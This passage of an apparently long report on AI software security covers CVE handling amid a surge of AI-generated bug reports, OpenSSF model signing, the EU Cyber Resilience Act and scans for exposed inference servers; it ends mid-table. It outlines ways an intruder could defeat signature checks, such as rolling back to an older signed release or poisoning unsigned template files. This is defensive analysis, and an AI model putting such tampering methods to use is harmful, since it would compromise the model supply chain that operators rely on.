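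According to VulDB's *CVE Numbering Authority* page, VulDB first asks the responsible CNA, if there is one, to accept or reject a report. If the CNA rejects or disputes it, VulDB continues to process the request itself. A vendor can therefore lose control of how a record describes its product, which gives vendors a reason to engage with reports.

Even a quick response can leave part of the problem in place. vLLM's developers responded to CVE-2025-62164 by turning off prompt embeddings, a feature that lets users send numbers instead of text to a model. GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) records that this did not address the cause, so an attacker could still disrupt a server if its operator had turned the feature back on. The second advisory appeared in January 2026. CVE rules let a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) cover a remaining weakness with either the old identifier or a new one. An operator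 whose scanner marks the original CVE as fixed may not notice the follow-up.

### Software that nobody maintains

TorchServe's developers stopped maintaining it in 2025. According to Debian's security tracker, CVE-2026-123974 affects all versions, so operators cannot fix the flaw by upgrading.

The CVE Program tells CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to keep assigning identifiers for products that no longer receive fixes. If a record covers only such products, the CNA must add the tag "unsupported-when-assigned". But a CNA must not treat the end of support as a vulnerability in itself. An abandoned inference server with no known flaws can therefore pass a vulnerability scan, even though nobody will fix the next reported flaw.

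Operators need a separate list showing what software they run and whether anyone still supports it. The lasting solution for an unsupported server is to replace it with a maintained one. Until then, operators can sandbox it, block connections from outside and remove any credentials it does not need.

### More reports, and more convincing ones

AI has made it much easier to look for flaws and write reports about them. Some of the clearest figures come from outside the AI software stack. Samsen Knowledge's *AI-generated security reports have shifted from spam to credible flood* summarises accounts by maintainers of curl, the Linux kernel and the network program HAProxy. Over two years, reports rose more than tenfold, from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in early April 2026. ThreatCluster's *AI Vulnerabilities Surge as Open Source Security Teams Struggle to Keep Up* mentions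 a team whose reports went from 7 to 112 in one month. Both pages are second-hand summaries, but people who handle CVEs also described increases of tenfold or more at a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July.

Published CVEs have grown more slowly than vulnerability reports. *Vibe Security Researchers* (2026), by the developers of the colour management library Little CMS, cites 15,176 new CVE records in the first quarter of 2026, up 19 per cent from the previous quarter. Each report needs human review before it becomes a CVE, which holds the total down. The quarter also ended before the sharpest rise. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, in which 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 high and critical vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. The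 rise began in April, when Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model.

Maintainers complain mainly that checking a report now takes longer than producing one. Little CMS's developers write that false reports waste engineers' time and that exaggerated ones distract from real security work. Participants in the CVE Program's forum described reports that cited nonexistent functions, presented ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities or ignored a project's stated security assumptions. Reports that were obviously poor were becoming less common, but this did not always help, because a well-written report can still be wrong and takes longer to disprove.

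Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the forum that models tend to exaggerate severity when asked for a score. They do better when they answer the individual questions behind the score against defined criteria.

At the forum, researchers generally reported more positive effects from automation than maintainers did, and some participants said that AI reports now included better demonstrations. In May, on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), one researcher questioned whether duplicates were common. The researcher had sent about a dozen reports to a major project, and nobody had called any of them invalid or duplicate. Another participant replied that this proved little, because many projects now delete AI-generated reports without answering.

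The researcher also argued that duplicate reports help maintainers decide what to fix first. The other participant partly agreed, and suggested that a flaw several people find independently is already close to public, so the project may need to end the embargo and release a fix quickly (Openwall, 2026). This is a serious problem for a process like Triton's, which depended on nobody else finding and using the flaws for 81 days.

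Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security, a company that analyses vulnerability data, warned the forum not to treat the growth in CVEs as a catastrophe. He argued that the CVE Program exists to name vulnerabilities, and that only a small share of them need urgent action. This is more reassuring for companies that choose which fixes to install than for maintainers, who have to examine a report before they know whether it matters.

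### Sharing the extra work

NIST, the US standards agency that runs the NVD, announced in April 2026 that it would add its own analysis only to the highest-risk CVEs, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). A flaw in a little-known inference server may therefore have a CVE but no NIST analysis to help operators judge it. The CVE Program nearly lost its federal funding in 2025.

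Other measures shift work back to the people who find flaws. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets conditions for leading AI companies that want to assign identifiers to flaws their models find. A person must validate each finding, and the company must supply evidence that others can reproduce and, where feasible, a proposed fix. The company may not assign identifiers for products whose vendors are CNAs. For other products, it must contact the developers and wait 72 hours so they can choose a different CNA. The pilot lasts six months, after which the CVE Program will review it.

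Smaller companies are also gaining the power to assign CVEs. AISLE, which uses AI to find flaws, received permission in August 2026 to assign them for other developers' software when no other CVE Numbering Authority covers it, according to ThreatCluster's *AISLE Expands CVE Numbering Authority Scope Under ENISA*. This may speed up records for small projects, but it lets a company that benefits from finding many flaws decide which ones get CVEs.

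Projects can ask for better reports too. A writer on longform.social proposes that security policies require reporters to respect maintainers' time, especially by keeping the first message short. At the CVE forum, Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA said that security policies can also give AI tools context that reduces false alarms. PyTorch's list of exclusions could provide such context if the person running the tool supplies it. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine presented MINT, a system under development that checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist, before a maintainer has to read the report.

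None of this increases the number of people who can write and review fixes. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the forum that about 80 per cent of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no human changes, though people still reviewed them. A bank with its own engineers and frequent releases can work this way more easily than a volunteer project, where the same few people may have to assess reports, review fixes and publish new versions.

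## Model signing and the programmes of open-source foundations

Someone who breaks into a model hub or a company's storage can replace a model's files, and even a fully patched server can load the replacements. A safe format such as safetensors does not show who produced the files. Model signing attaches a cryptographic signature that shows who published a model and that its files are unchanged.

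The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. Developers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer led the work. In June they published the signature format as a separate standard, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), so that others could write compatible tools in languages besides Python.

### How one signature covers a whole model

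An OMS signature covers all of a model's files together, as Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025). Signing and checking a model takes four steps:

1. The signing program hashes each file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short number, and changing even one character of the file gives a completely different number.
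2. The program lists every file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, then saves the manifest and signature together in a separate file. The model's own files stay as they were.
4. Before loading the model, the user's program checks the signature and confirms that it came from the expected signer. It then hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the manifest.

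A signer can use a bare key, but the user must then already have the matching public key. If the signer uses a certificate instead, a trusted authority vouches for the public key. With Sigstore, an OpenSSF signing service, the signer doesn't need to keep a key. The signer logs in through a provider such as GitHub or Google, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate tied to that account. A public log records the signing, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). To verify the signature, the user must specify which account and login provider to expect. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's AI/ML working group, recommended Sigstore in a 2026 OpenSSF podcast because signers have no long-lived key that could leak.

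Suppose a model has three files, and an intruder at the hub has altered the tokenizer. The hashes below are shortened and invented.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | 4b1e… | 4b1e… | Yes |
| model.safetensors | 91c7… | 91c7… | Yes |
| tokenizer.json | d20a… | 7f38… | No |

The check fails for the whole model, although the weights are intact. If the publisher had signed each file separately, an attacker could have combined validly signed files from different versions. Red Hat ran a similar test on a real model, IBM's Granite 3.2. After its config.json was deleted, verification failed with the error "Signature mismatch".

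The intruder could try to hide the change in several ways:

| What the intruder does | Result |
|---|---|
| Writes the new tokenizer's hash into the manifest | The signature no longer fits the manifest, so the check fails |
| Signs a new manifest with a different key | The check fails if the user specified the expected signer |
| Leaves the three files alone and adds a fourth | The check fails, unless the user has told the program to ignore unsigned files |
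| Deletes the signature | The model loads, unless the user's software refuses unsigned models |
| Replaces all three files and the signature with an older release | The check succeeds |

The older release passes because the publisher signed it. An attacker could use this to bring back a version with a known fault. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes that the user's policy also specify the model's name and, where possible, its version.

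### The time needed to hash a large model

Hashing requires reading every byte, which could be slow for a 140 GB model. Kliukovkin measured the time on a cloud machine. Downloading 140 GB took about 37 minutes, and hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1 per cent. Hashing it afterwards took the total to about 57 minutes, because the machine had to read the whole model back from disk. These figures leave out the time to check the signature itself, which doesn't depend on the model's size.

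*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) is less favourable, describing hashing on ordinary processors as impractical in production if a company wants to sign and check models at every stage of development, because some models exceed a terabyte. This does not contradict Kliukovkin, whose download ran at only about 63 MB per second, far slower than a processor core can hash, so the hashing added no visible delay. With much faster storage, the processor could become the bottleneck, and a company that retrains a model repeatedly has to hash it many times.

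### What a valid signature does not show

A signature does not show that the weights are harmless. A developer can sign a model that misbehaves in certain situations, and nobody can rule this out by inspecting the weights. Someone may also have altered the model before the developer signed it. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, notes in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication. The group recommends signing as early as possible and adding another signature at publication.

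A signature also does not show that the signer is trustworthy. Anyone can open an account and sign, and an attacker who takes over a publisher's account can produce valid signatures in the publisher's name. NVIDIA now uses OMS for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* states that "Signing does not prove a skill is safe", and NVIDIA's developers scan and review a skill before signing it.

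Signing a model does not remove the risk of loading it. The verification program treats each file as plain bytes, so it can check a pickle without running it. But if torch.load then opens the pickle with its restrictions off, it will run any code inside. A signed file could also exploit a flaw in the loader, such as the memory error in PyTorch's weights-only mode. A company that wants to exclude pickle needs its own rule, which CoSAI gives as an example of a policy separate from the signature.

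A model signature protects only the files listed in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other supporting files that publishers often leave unsigned. Signing the entire release and checking it before use prevents the attack.

Model files can also change after verification. In the Kubernetes design that Kliukovkin proposes, a program verifies the model once, when a group of containers starts. A malicious container in the same group could then modify the files before the server reads them.

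### Signed originals and unsigned copies

Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantized copy in GGUF format instead of the files the developer signed. Someone other than the developer has usually converted this copy from the original. The converter can sign it, but the signature shows only who made the copy, and a dishonest converter could sign a sabotaged one.

The user could in principle repeat the conversion and compare the results. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined whether publishers provide enough information to do this. Of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 contained usable files. The original weights and other source data were available for 148 of these. None recorded the software environment used for the conversion, partly because GGUF has no field for it.

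The environment matters because compilers can round intermediate results differently, which changes the converted weights slightly. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the files in the most common four-bit format. After they added the compiler's rounding setting and, for some models, the precision the converter chose for each tensor, they reproduced seven of the eight files exactly on x86 processors and five on Arm.

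These results show that users cannot normally check whether the popular copies are malicious, though the results don't suggest that they are. One compiler setting made the output identical on all the platforms that Liu and Tsai tested and barely affected the model's quality, but llama.cpp does not use it by default. People who convert models could adopt that setting and sign a list of everything they used, so that others could repeat the conversion and compare the results. This would not detect sabotage in the original model.

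### Who signs models and who checks them

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalogue marks them with a "Signed" badge. Some, such as Llama 3.1, come from other developers. The signature on NVIDIA's copy of Llama shows that NVIDIA published it but doesn't show that Meta trained it.

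NVIDIA's packaged inference servers, called NIM, automatically compare a download with stored checksums, which catches damaged files, but users have to check the signature themselves. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes a separate procedure in which the user finds the model's version in the server's settings, downloads the model, signature and certificate, and runs the OpenSSF tool. This verifies a second copy of the model, not the files the server has already loaded, so few operators are likely to do it routinely.

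Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, has automated more of the process. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle account, and verifies the signature on the hub. In the 2026 podcast, Maruseac described the integration as working. Neither account gives the share of Kaggle's models that are signed. A signature made during upload can reveal later changes to the model, but not changes made before the upload.

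IBM signs its Granite models with a Sigstore identity. In *Signature verification*, IBM calls the feature experimental and tells users to verify the signatures themselves. The AI company Cohere has also adopted model signing, according to OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026).

Hugging Face is the most important gap in OMS adoption because so many people download models from it. Maruseac did not include it among the hubs that had adopted OMS. A publisher can upload an OMS signature there as an ordinary file, but the signature helps only users who know to check it.

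The loaders do not check signatures themselves. Maruseac said signature checks could be added to PyTorch and JAX, Google's machine learning framework, in the future, and invited volunteers to add them to tools like Ollama.

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a Kubernetes add-on that checks a model before its containers start and blocks them if the check fails. It acts only on workloads that the operator has labelled, so it skips any that the operator forgets to label. Sigstore's developers called the add-on alpha software, although Red Hat has since included it in a product. Kliukovkin has proposed building checks into KServe, a system for running models on Kubernetes. His design can also block unsigned models, but KServe's maintainers were still reviewing it in July 2026.

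| Hub, vendor or tool | Signs models | Checks signatures |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's catalogue | All models NVIDIA publishes | By hand |
| Kaggle | During upload | Automatically on the hub, by hand after download |
| IBM Granite | Yes, as an experimental feature | By hand |
| Hugging Face | Not a named adopter; publishers can add signature files | By hand, if the publisher provides a signature |
| PyTorch, JAX and Ollama | – | Not yet |
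| Sigstore's Kubernetes add-on | – | Automatically, for labelled workloads |
| KServe | – | Proposed |

Publishers sign models more often than users check the signatures, and no widely used loader checks them by default. For most users, a signed model is therefore no safer today than an unsigned one. Signatures still help companies that build their own checks, and after a break-in, investigators could use them to find out which files had changed.

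### What OpenSSF's AI group has produced

The AI/ML working group's main software is the signing tool. Its first stable release caused trouble for some early users, who had built on a test format that the developers then dropped. According to the group's report to OpenSSF's technical council, version 1.1 added support for hardware security keys, private Sigstore servers and the BLAKE3 hash function. A team in the group from Intel and Purdue University is also working on hashing with GPUs, which could help companies that need to check very large models often.

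Version 2 is meant to combine a model's signature with other signed statements, such as test scores or a record that one model is a quantized copy of another. Keeping each statement in its own file could leave a model with more signature files than weight files, so the developers have proposed a single file with one statement per line. Maruseac acknowledged that somebody could then delete a line, and the group had not settled on a solution.

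The group's other work includes:

- **Courses and guides.** A free course on secure development with AI opened in October 2025. The group also helped to write OpenSSF's guide to giving security instructions to AI coding assistants.
- **Cyber reasoning systems.** These programs find and repair software flaws automatically. A team is adapting entries from AIxCC, a US government competition, for open-source projects. OpenSSF has accepted one of them, FuzzingBrain, and was considering another early in 2026. The team aims for reports and fixes that maintainers can trust, so as not to add to the flood they already receive.
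- **SAFE-MCP.** This project concerns the security of agents that use tools through the Model Context Protocol. It involves the OpenID Foundation and OWASP, two organisations that work on login standards and web security. The team has since widened its scope to other agent protocols and coding tools.

OpenSSF has three levels of project maturity. Model signing and SAFE-Framework, which appears to be SAFE-MCP's new name, are at the lowest, "sandbox", and Sigstore is at the highest.

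### Do these bodies mostly write guidance?

OpenSSF's own reports partly support the critics. The working group opened its early 2026 report with seven achievements from the previous quarter. One was a pair of software releases, one was a course, and the other five involved starting, redirecting or restarting groups and meetings. In November, OpenSSF (2026) announced more AI security resources: a guide, a survey report and its membership of MOSAIC, another body that coordinates AI security standards. But a year of programming can take up no more space in such a list than a meeting, and the signing tool is working software that NVIDIA and IBM use.

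The criticism applies better to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), whose workstreams include a list of risks and controls, a checklist, a scorecard and design patterns for agents. Such documents can still lead to practical changes, because a company deciding whether to sign its models needs a reason to do so as well as a tool. OpenSSF's working group credits the coalition's signing paper with helping adoption, and IBM and Cohere began signing models as part of that collaboration.

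The PyTorch Foundation mainly hosts code. It does not necessarily pay the maintainers of the projects it hosts, and Hugging Face employees still lead the work on safetensors. Audits can also come from outside foundations, as safetensors was audited three years before it joined.

Alpha-Omega, a fund associated with OpenSSF, comes closest to paying for maintenance directly, with grants for security staff and audits at important open-source projects. One grant paid for a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, which runs the package index that distributes PyTorch, vLLM and Ray. AI software benefits from such work even when the grant isn't aimed at AI.

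| Body | Main output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF's AI/ML working group | Code, courses and guides | The model-signing tool |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Documents | The paper on signing models |
| PyTorch Foundation | A shared home for code | PyTorch, vLLM, Ray and safetensors |
| Alpha-Omega | Grants for staff and audits | A security developer for Python |

Industry started at least five more programmes between May and July 2026 in response to the surge in vulnerability reports. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, lists Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, Athena from the security company Chainguard, the Linux Foundation's Akrites, the financial industry alliance OSERA, and NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance. The programmes aim to fix vulnerabilities faster, partly by using AI.

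Lightwell has $5 billion behind it, but it is unclear how much this will help the AI software stack. A Red Hat engineer told Poireault that the project's mission is to meet the needs of Red Hat's enterprise customers, so a popular library could benefit a great deal, while a small inference server that few of those customers use may get none of the money.

The new programmes will help maintainers most if they pay for fixing vulnerabilities as well as finding them. Quincy Castro, Chainguard's head of security, told Poireault that banks had contacted the company because they had used AI models to find vulnerabilities they were "not equipped to fix".

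## Government guidance and legal duties

Governments have mostly offered advice on securing AI software, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets legal security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Its duty to report attacks took effect in September 2026, and most of its other requirements take effect in December 2027.

### The 2024 guidance for operators

In April 2024 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* jointly with CISA, the FBI and security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for organisations that run AI systems developed by somebody else, on their own machines or in a private cloud. Its stated audience is defence contractors and the owners of US national security systems (NSA, 2024), but most of the advice would suit any company with its own inference server.

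The agencies tell operators to run models inside hardened containers or virtual machines, and to set firewalls to allow only listed connections. They present containers and virtual machines as alternatives, although an ordinary container provides weaker isolation than a virtual machine.

Every exposed interface should use an encrypted connection and check who is calling and what that caller may do. In 2024, Ray's operators would have needed a proxy to meet this recommendation. People should log in with a second factor that resists phishing.

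The agencies give more specific advice on validating models. Before running a downloaded model on the company's network, operators should inspect it in a separate secure zone, check its signatures and checksums, and scan it with AI-specific scanners "if and when available". The agencies mention safetensors only as an example of something to encrypt. They do not recommend it over pickle, although switching would remove the danger that the scanners look for.

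Patching gets the least attention in the guidance. The agencies tell operators to follow hardware makers' notices, including those for GPUs, and to install the updates. But under the heading "Update and patch regularly", their only instruction is to re-evaluate a model after changing its version. The guidance sets no deadline for patching an inference server, although attackers can act within days of an advisory, as they did with LMDeploy.

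### The UK code and the European standard

The 2024 guidance expanded on *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in November 2023 with the backing of 19 international partners. Two later texts build on the same guidelines. The first, the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, was published on 31 January 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. The code is voluntary, so "shall" marks what an organisation has to do to follow the code and creates no legal duty.

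The government then submitted the code to ETSI, a European standards body, as the basis for an international standard. ETSI published a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted a full European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* describes the British code and the 2023 guidelines as the European standard's two foundations.

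The provisions on infrastructure and supply chains are almost identical in the two texts. According to ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), developers and operators have to:

- evaluate their access controls and choose appropriate measures for interfaces, models and data
- publish a policy on how to report vulnerabilities
- justify in writing any use of a poorly documented or poorly secured component, assess its risks and add controls to compensate.

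Developers must also keep development and model tuning in separate environments, supply security patches where possible, and publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they release. ETSI says the hashes are meant to let others verify that a component is authentic. An unsigned hash cannot do this if an attacker can replace it along with the model.

These requirements are broad enough to fit many kinds of system, but they leave the hardest decisions open. An operator who judged it appropriate could meet the access control provision with an API key that protects only some of a server's routes. Neither text mentions memory-safe languages or model file formats.

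It is also unclear how far they apply to people who write inference servers. Both texts define a "developer" as someone who creates or adapts an AI model or system. An inference server is not a model, and it becomes a system that can generate anything only when somebody loads a model into it. The British code refers many ordinary software vendors to a separate code of practice for software.

The UK government has promised to update its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) to mirror ETSI's final version, but the page that hosts the code still listed no update in May 2026. This matters little in practice because the two texts are so similar.

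### NIST's unfinished control overlays

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and adapts them to it. NIST proposed a set of overlays for AI in an August 2025 concept paper and released an annotated outline of one in January 2026. It plans to put the outline's content into two formal reports (NIST, 2026).

NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, showed no public draft of a complete overlay when NIST last updated it on 20 October 2026. The update changed the project's name. An executive order of 29 September tells US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the new title refers to the same systems.

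NIST has proposed five overlays, for generative models, predictive models, single AI agents, groups of agents, and controls for developers. The January outline covers predictive models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan. The overlays for generative models and for developers would be more useful to people who run or write software like vLLM, but NIST has not released an outline of either.

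Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* says the overlays will complement another NIST draft, the Cyber AI Profile, and help organisations adapt their basic security measures to their circumstances. An overlay could be more precise than the British and European texts, because SP 800-53 already defines its controls in detail.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

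The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) places most of its duties on manufacturers, meaning whoever puts a product on the EU market under their own name. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer has to assess each new product's risks and, where applicable:

- release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities
- give it a secure default configuration
- protect it from unauthorised access, for example with authentication
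- limit the parts that an attacker can reach, and reduce the harm that a successful attack can do.

If a company sold a model-training machine with Ray installed, and Ray accepted jobs from anyone on the network, the company would find it hard to argue that the default was secure. A warning in the manual would probably not be enough. The CVE Program's rules make an exception for well-documented insecure defaults, but the Act's only stated exception is for a product tailor-made for a business customer who agrees to a different configuration. The manual must also contain warnings, including about foreseeable misuse that could create a serious risk. Such misuse likely includes binding a server to every network interface.

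Manufacturers must also handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, which lasts at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. They have to list the product's main software components in a machine-readable file, fix flaws without delay, provide free security updates and publish information about the flaws they have fixed. They also need a policy for receiving reports from researchers. A large vendor's product security incident response team (PSIRT) already does much of this.

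A manufacturer may fix only the latest version of its software if customers can move to it for free and don't have to pay to adapt their systems. This suits AI software, which is released often. However, the exemption might not apply if a new version no longer runs on a customer's older GPUs.

National authorities can fine a manufacturer that breaks the main requirements up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

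The Act classes hypervisors and container runtimes, which are used for sandboxing, as important products that must go through a stricter assessment before sale. Model loaders, inference servers and cluster schedulers are not classed as important, so their manufacturers can normally assess and declare compliance themselves.

EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, marks the Act as changed since its publication, but the consolidated text has the original's date, 20 November 2024, which suggests a correction rather than a later amendment. The main deadlines had not moved by the summer of 2026, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*.

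The European Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act explains how the Commission interprets the law. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the guidance was adopted on 27 July 2026 and is not legally binding, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects it to influence national authorities.

### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report both attacks that exploit a vulnerability in their products and severe incidents that affect the products' security. This reporting duty also covers products that were already on sale, which the Act's other requirements will affect only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after December 2027.

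| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

The vulnerability can be in a component that somebody else wrote. If a company sells a product that contains LMDeploy and learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that attackers are exploiting a flaw in it, the company must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. It must also tell affected users how to protect themselves. If the company is too slow, the authorities can tell them instead.

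Reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single website. cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026) confirms that the site opened on the day the duty began. American companies that sell in the EU must also report. An American company without an EU office reports in the country of its authorised representative or, if it has none, of its main importer, distributor or group of users.

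Collecting these reports creates a risk, because details of flaws that have no fix yet would help an attacker who broke into the system. The early warning can be brief, which limits what an attacker could learn from it. The national team that receives a report normally shares it with its counterparts in other affected countries, but can delay this for security reasons. On 11 December 2025, the European Commission adopted more detailed rules for these delays.

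### Open-source projects and their stewards

Much of the AI software stack is free, and the Act covers free software only when somebody supplies it commercially. Charging for the software is the clearest example of commercial supply, but charging for support at a profit or using the software to sell other services can also count. People who contribute code to a project they are not responsible for have no duties under the Act.

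The Act creates a separate category, the open-source software steward, for organisations that give long-term support to free software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities. It must report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it helps to develop the software. It must also report severe incidents that affect the development systems it provides, such as a break-in at a server that builds releases. Authorities cannot fine a steward for any breach of the Act.

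Only manufacturers already have to report under the CRA, because the article on their reports took effect early. Stewards' duties are in a different article, which applies from December 2027. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) could give the impression that both already have to report, since it lists them together under the heading of new reporting obligations. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page is clearer, describing the platform as open to stewards' reports "once applicable".

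The table shows how the Act would probably treat different people who work with vLLM.

| Person or organisation | Probable position | Duties under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| A volunteer who contributes code | Outside the Act | None |
| The Linux Foundation, which hosts vLLM through the PyTorch Foundation | Steward | Security policy, cooperation and some reporting, from December 2027 |
| A company that sells a product containing vLLM | Manufacturer | Reporting now, and everything else from December 2027 |
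| A company that sells access to models through a cloud service | Usually outside the Act | None, but an EU directive on network security applies to medium-sized and large cloud providers |
| A company that runs vLLM for its own staff | Outside the Act | None |

Borderline cases are likely because several companies employ maintainers of free AI tools and also sell services based on those tools. The Commission's final guidance adopted a broader definition of free and open-source software, as an industry coalition had requested. This may let more projects qualify for the lighter rules.

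A manufacturer that builds free components into its product must exercise due diligence in checking them. The Act lets the Commission set up voluntary schemes in which developers or users assess a free component's security, so that manufacturers don't each have to repeat the work.

### How the texts compare

NIST's overlays are missing from this table because the agency has not yet released one for the software that serves generative models.

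| Measure | NSA and partner agencies, 2024 | UK code and EN 304 223 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Advice | Voluntary | Law |
| Authentication | Required on exposed interfaces, with a second factor for people | "Appropriate" access controls | Protection from unauthorised access, and secure defaults |
| Isolation | Hardened containers or virtual machines | Separate environments for development and tuning | Less exposure and less harm from an attack, with no method named |
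| Safe loading | Inspect, scan and verify a model before use | Publish hashes, and assess risky components | No specific rule |
| Memory safety | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No specific rule |
| Disclosure | No advice on handling researchers' reports | A published policy | A policy, public details of fixed flaws and reports of attacks |

The Act's gap on memory safety is partly deliberate. EU lawmakers wanted requirements that set goals without choosing a technology, so the law would not go out of date. A manufacturer could cite Rust or a hardened memory allocator as its way of reducing the harm from an attack, but one that writes a new file parser in C++ does not have to explain the choice of language if its risk assessment supports the result.

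### Evidence of compliance

There seem to be no public figures on how many organisations follow the 2024 guidance, the British code or the European standard. The reporting duty is less than three months old, and ENISA's first report on trends in the notifications is not due until September 2028. The Commission must also assess by then how well the reporting platform works.

The best available evidence concerns awareness of the Cyber Resilience Act. *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an OpenSSF warning that 66 per cent of open-source practitioners were unaware of the Act's deadline and unready for it. The figure is a poor measure of compliance, because many of these people will never have duties under the Act. It is more worrying for manufacturers, who depend on open-source maintainers for fixes and component information.

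### Who should do the work?

Hammouchi and Lenzini complain that AI developers leave isolation to the operator. The agencies do the same in their 2024 guidance, where they ask each operator to add the login, sandbox and model checks that the software lacks. Thousands of companies then have to repeat work that a developer could have done once.

The agencies advise operators to "prefer" systems that are secure by design, meaning that the developer takes an active interest in the system's security once it is running. They also tell operators to demand from the main developer a threat model, which sets out the attacks the developer has considered, and to include security requirements in contracts.

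A government department that buys an AI system can write all these requirements into the contract. A company that downloads a free inference server has no such contract, and can act on the preference only if a safer tool exists that also does the job. The Cyber Resilience Act makes secure design a legal duty, but only where a commercial supplier can be held responsible. Even after December 2027, a team that installs a free tool directly from a volunteer project will depend on its own precautions and the maintainers' choice of defaults.

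## What scans of deployed systems show

A tool's documentation lists its default settings but doesn't show how people actually run it. Most public evidence about how people run these tools comes from internet scans, in which researchers contact many addresses and record the replies.

### How a scan finds a service and tests for a login

A scan for AI services usually has three steps:

1. A scanner tries to connect to the ports that AI tools normally use, such as 11434 for Ollama, at a huge number of addresses. Many researchers skip this step and search the records of Shodan, Censys or FOFA, which scan the internet continuously.
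2. The researchers identify the program from its reply. An Ollama server answers a plain web request with "Ollama is running", and other tools have a recognisable page title or icon.
3. The researchers send a harmless request, such as one for the list of models, without a password or key. If the list comes back, that function needs no login. A reply with status code 401 means that the server wants credentials.

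The third step often gives an unclear result. A "not found" reply can come from a protected server, a proxy that hides the route, or a different program. A gateway with a publicly known default key looks protected unless researchers try the key. Wiz did this with LiteLLM, but some researchers avoid it because it means logging in to someone else's system.

Scans also miscount in several ways:

- **Private networks.** A scan from outside cannot reach a server behind a firewall, so its results do not apply to all installations.
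- **Proxies.** A proxy with its own login page can hide which program is behind it. The scan then leaves out some of the best-protected services, which makes the rest look worse.
- **Decoys.** A scan may count these as open servers.
- **Duplicates.** One machine can have many addresses or domain names. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* describes 6,206 apparent services under a single domain, all at two addresses.

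### Logins and encryption across 15 frameworks

Hammouchi and Lenzini cite that study in their argument about open services. Its researchers searched FOFA's records for 15 AI tools on 20 April 2025 and found 320,102 services. About 41 per cent of them (129,811) used plain HTTP, which exposes prompts and any keys.

The researchers then tested a random sample of services for most of the tools. The table shows seven of them.

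| Tool | Services found | Services sampled | Answered a request without a login |
|---|---|---|---|
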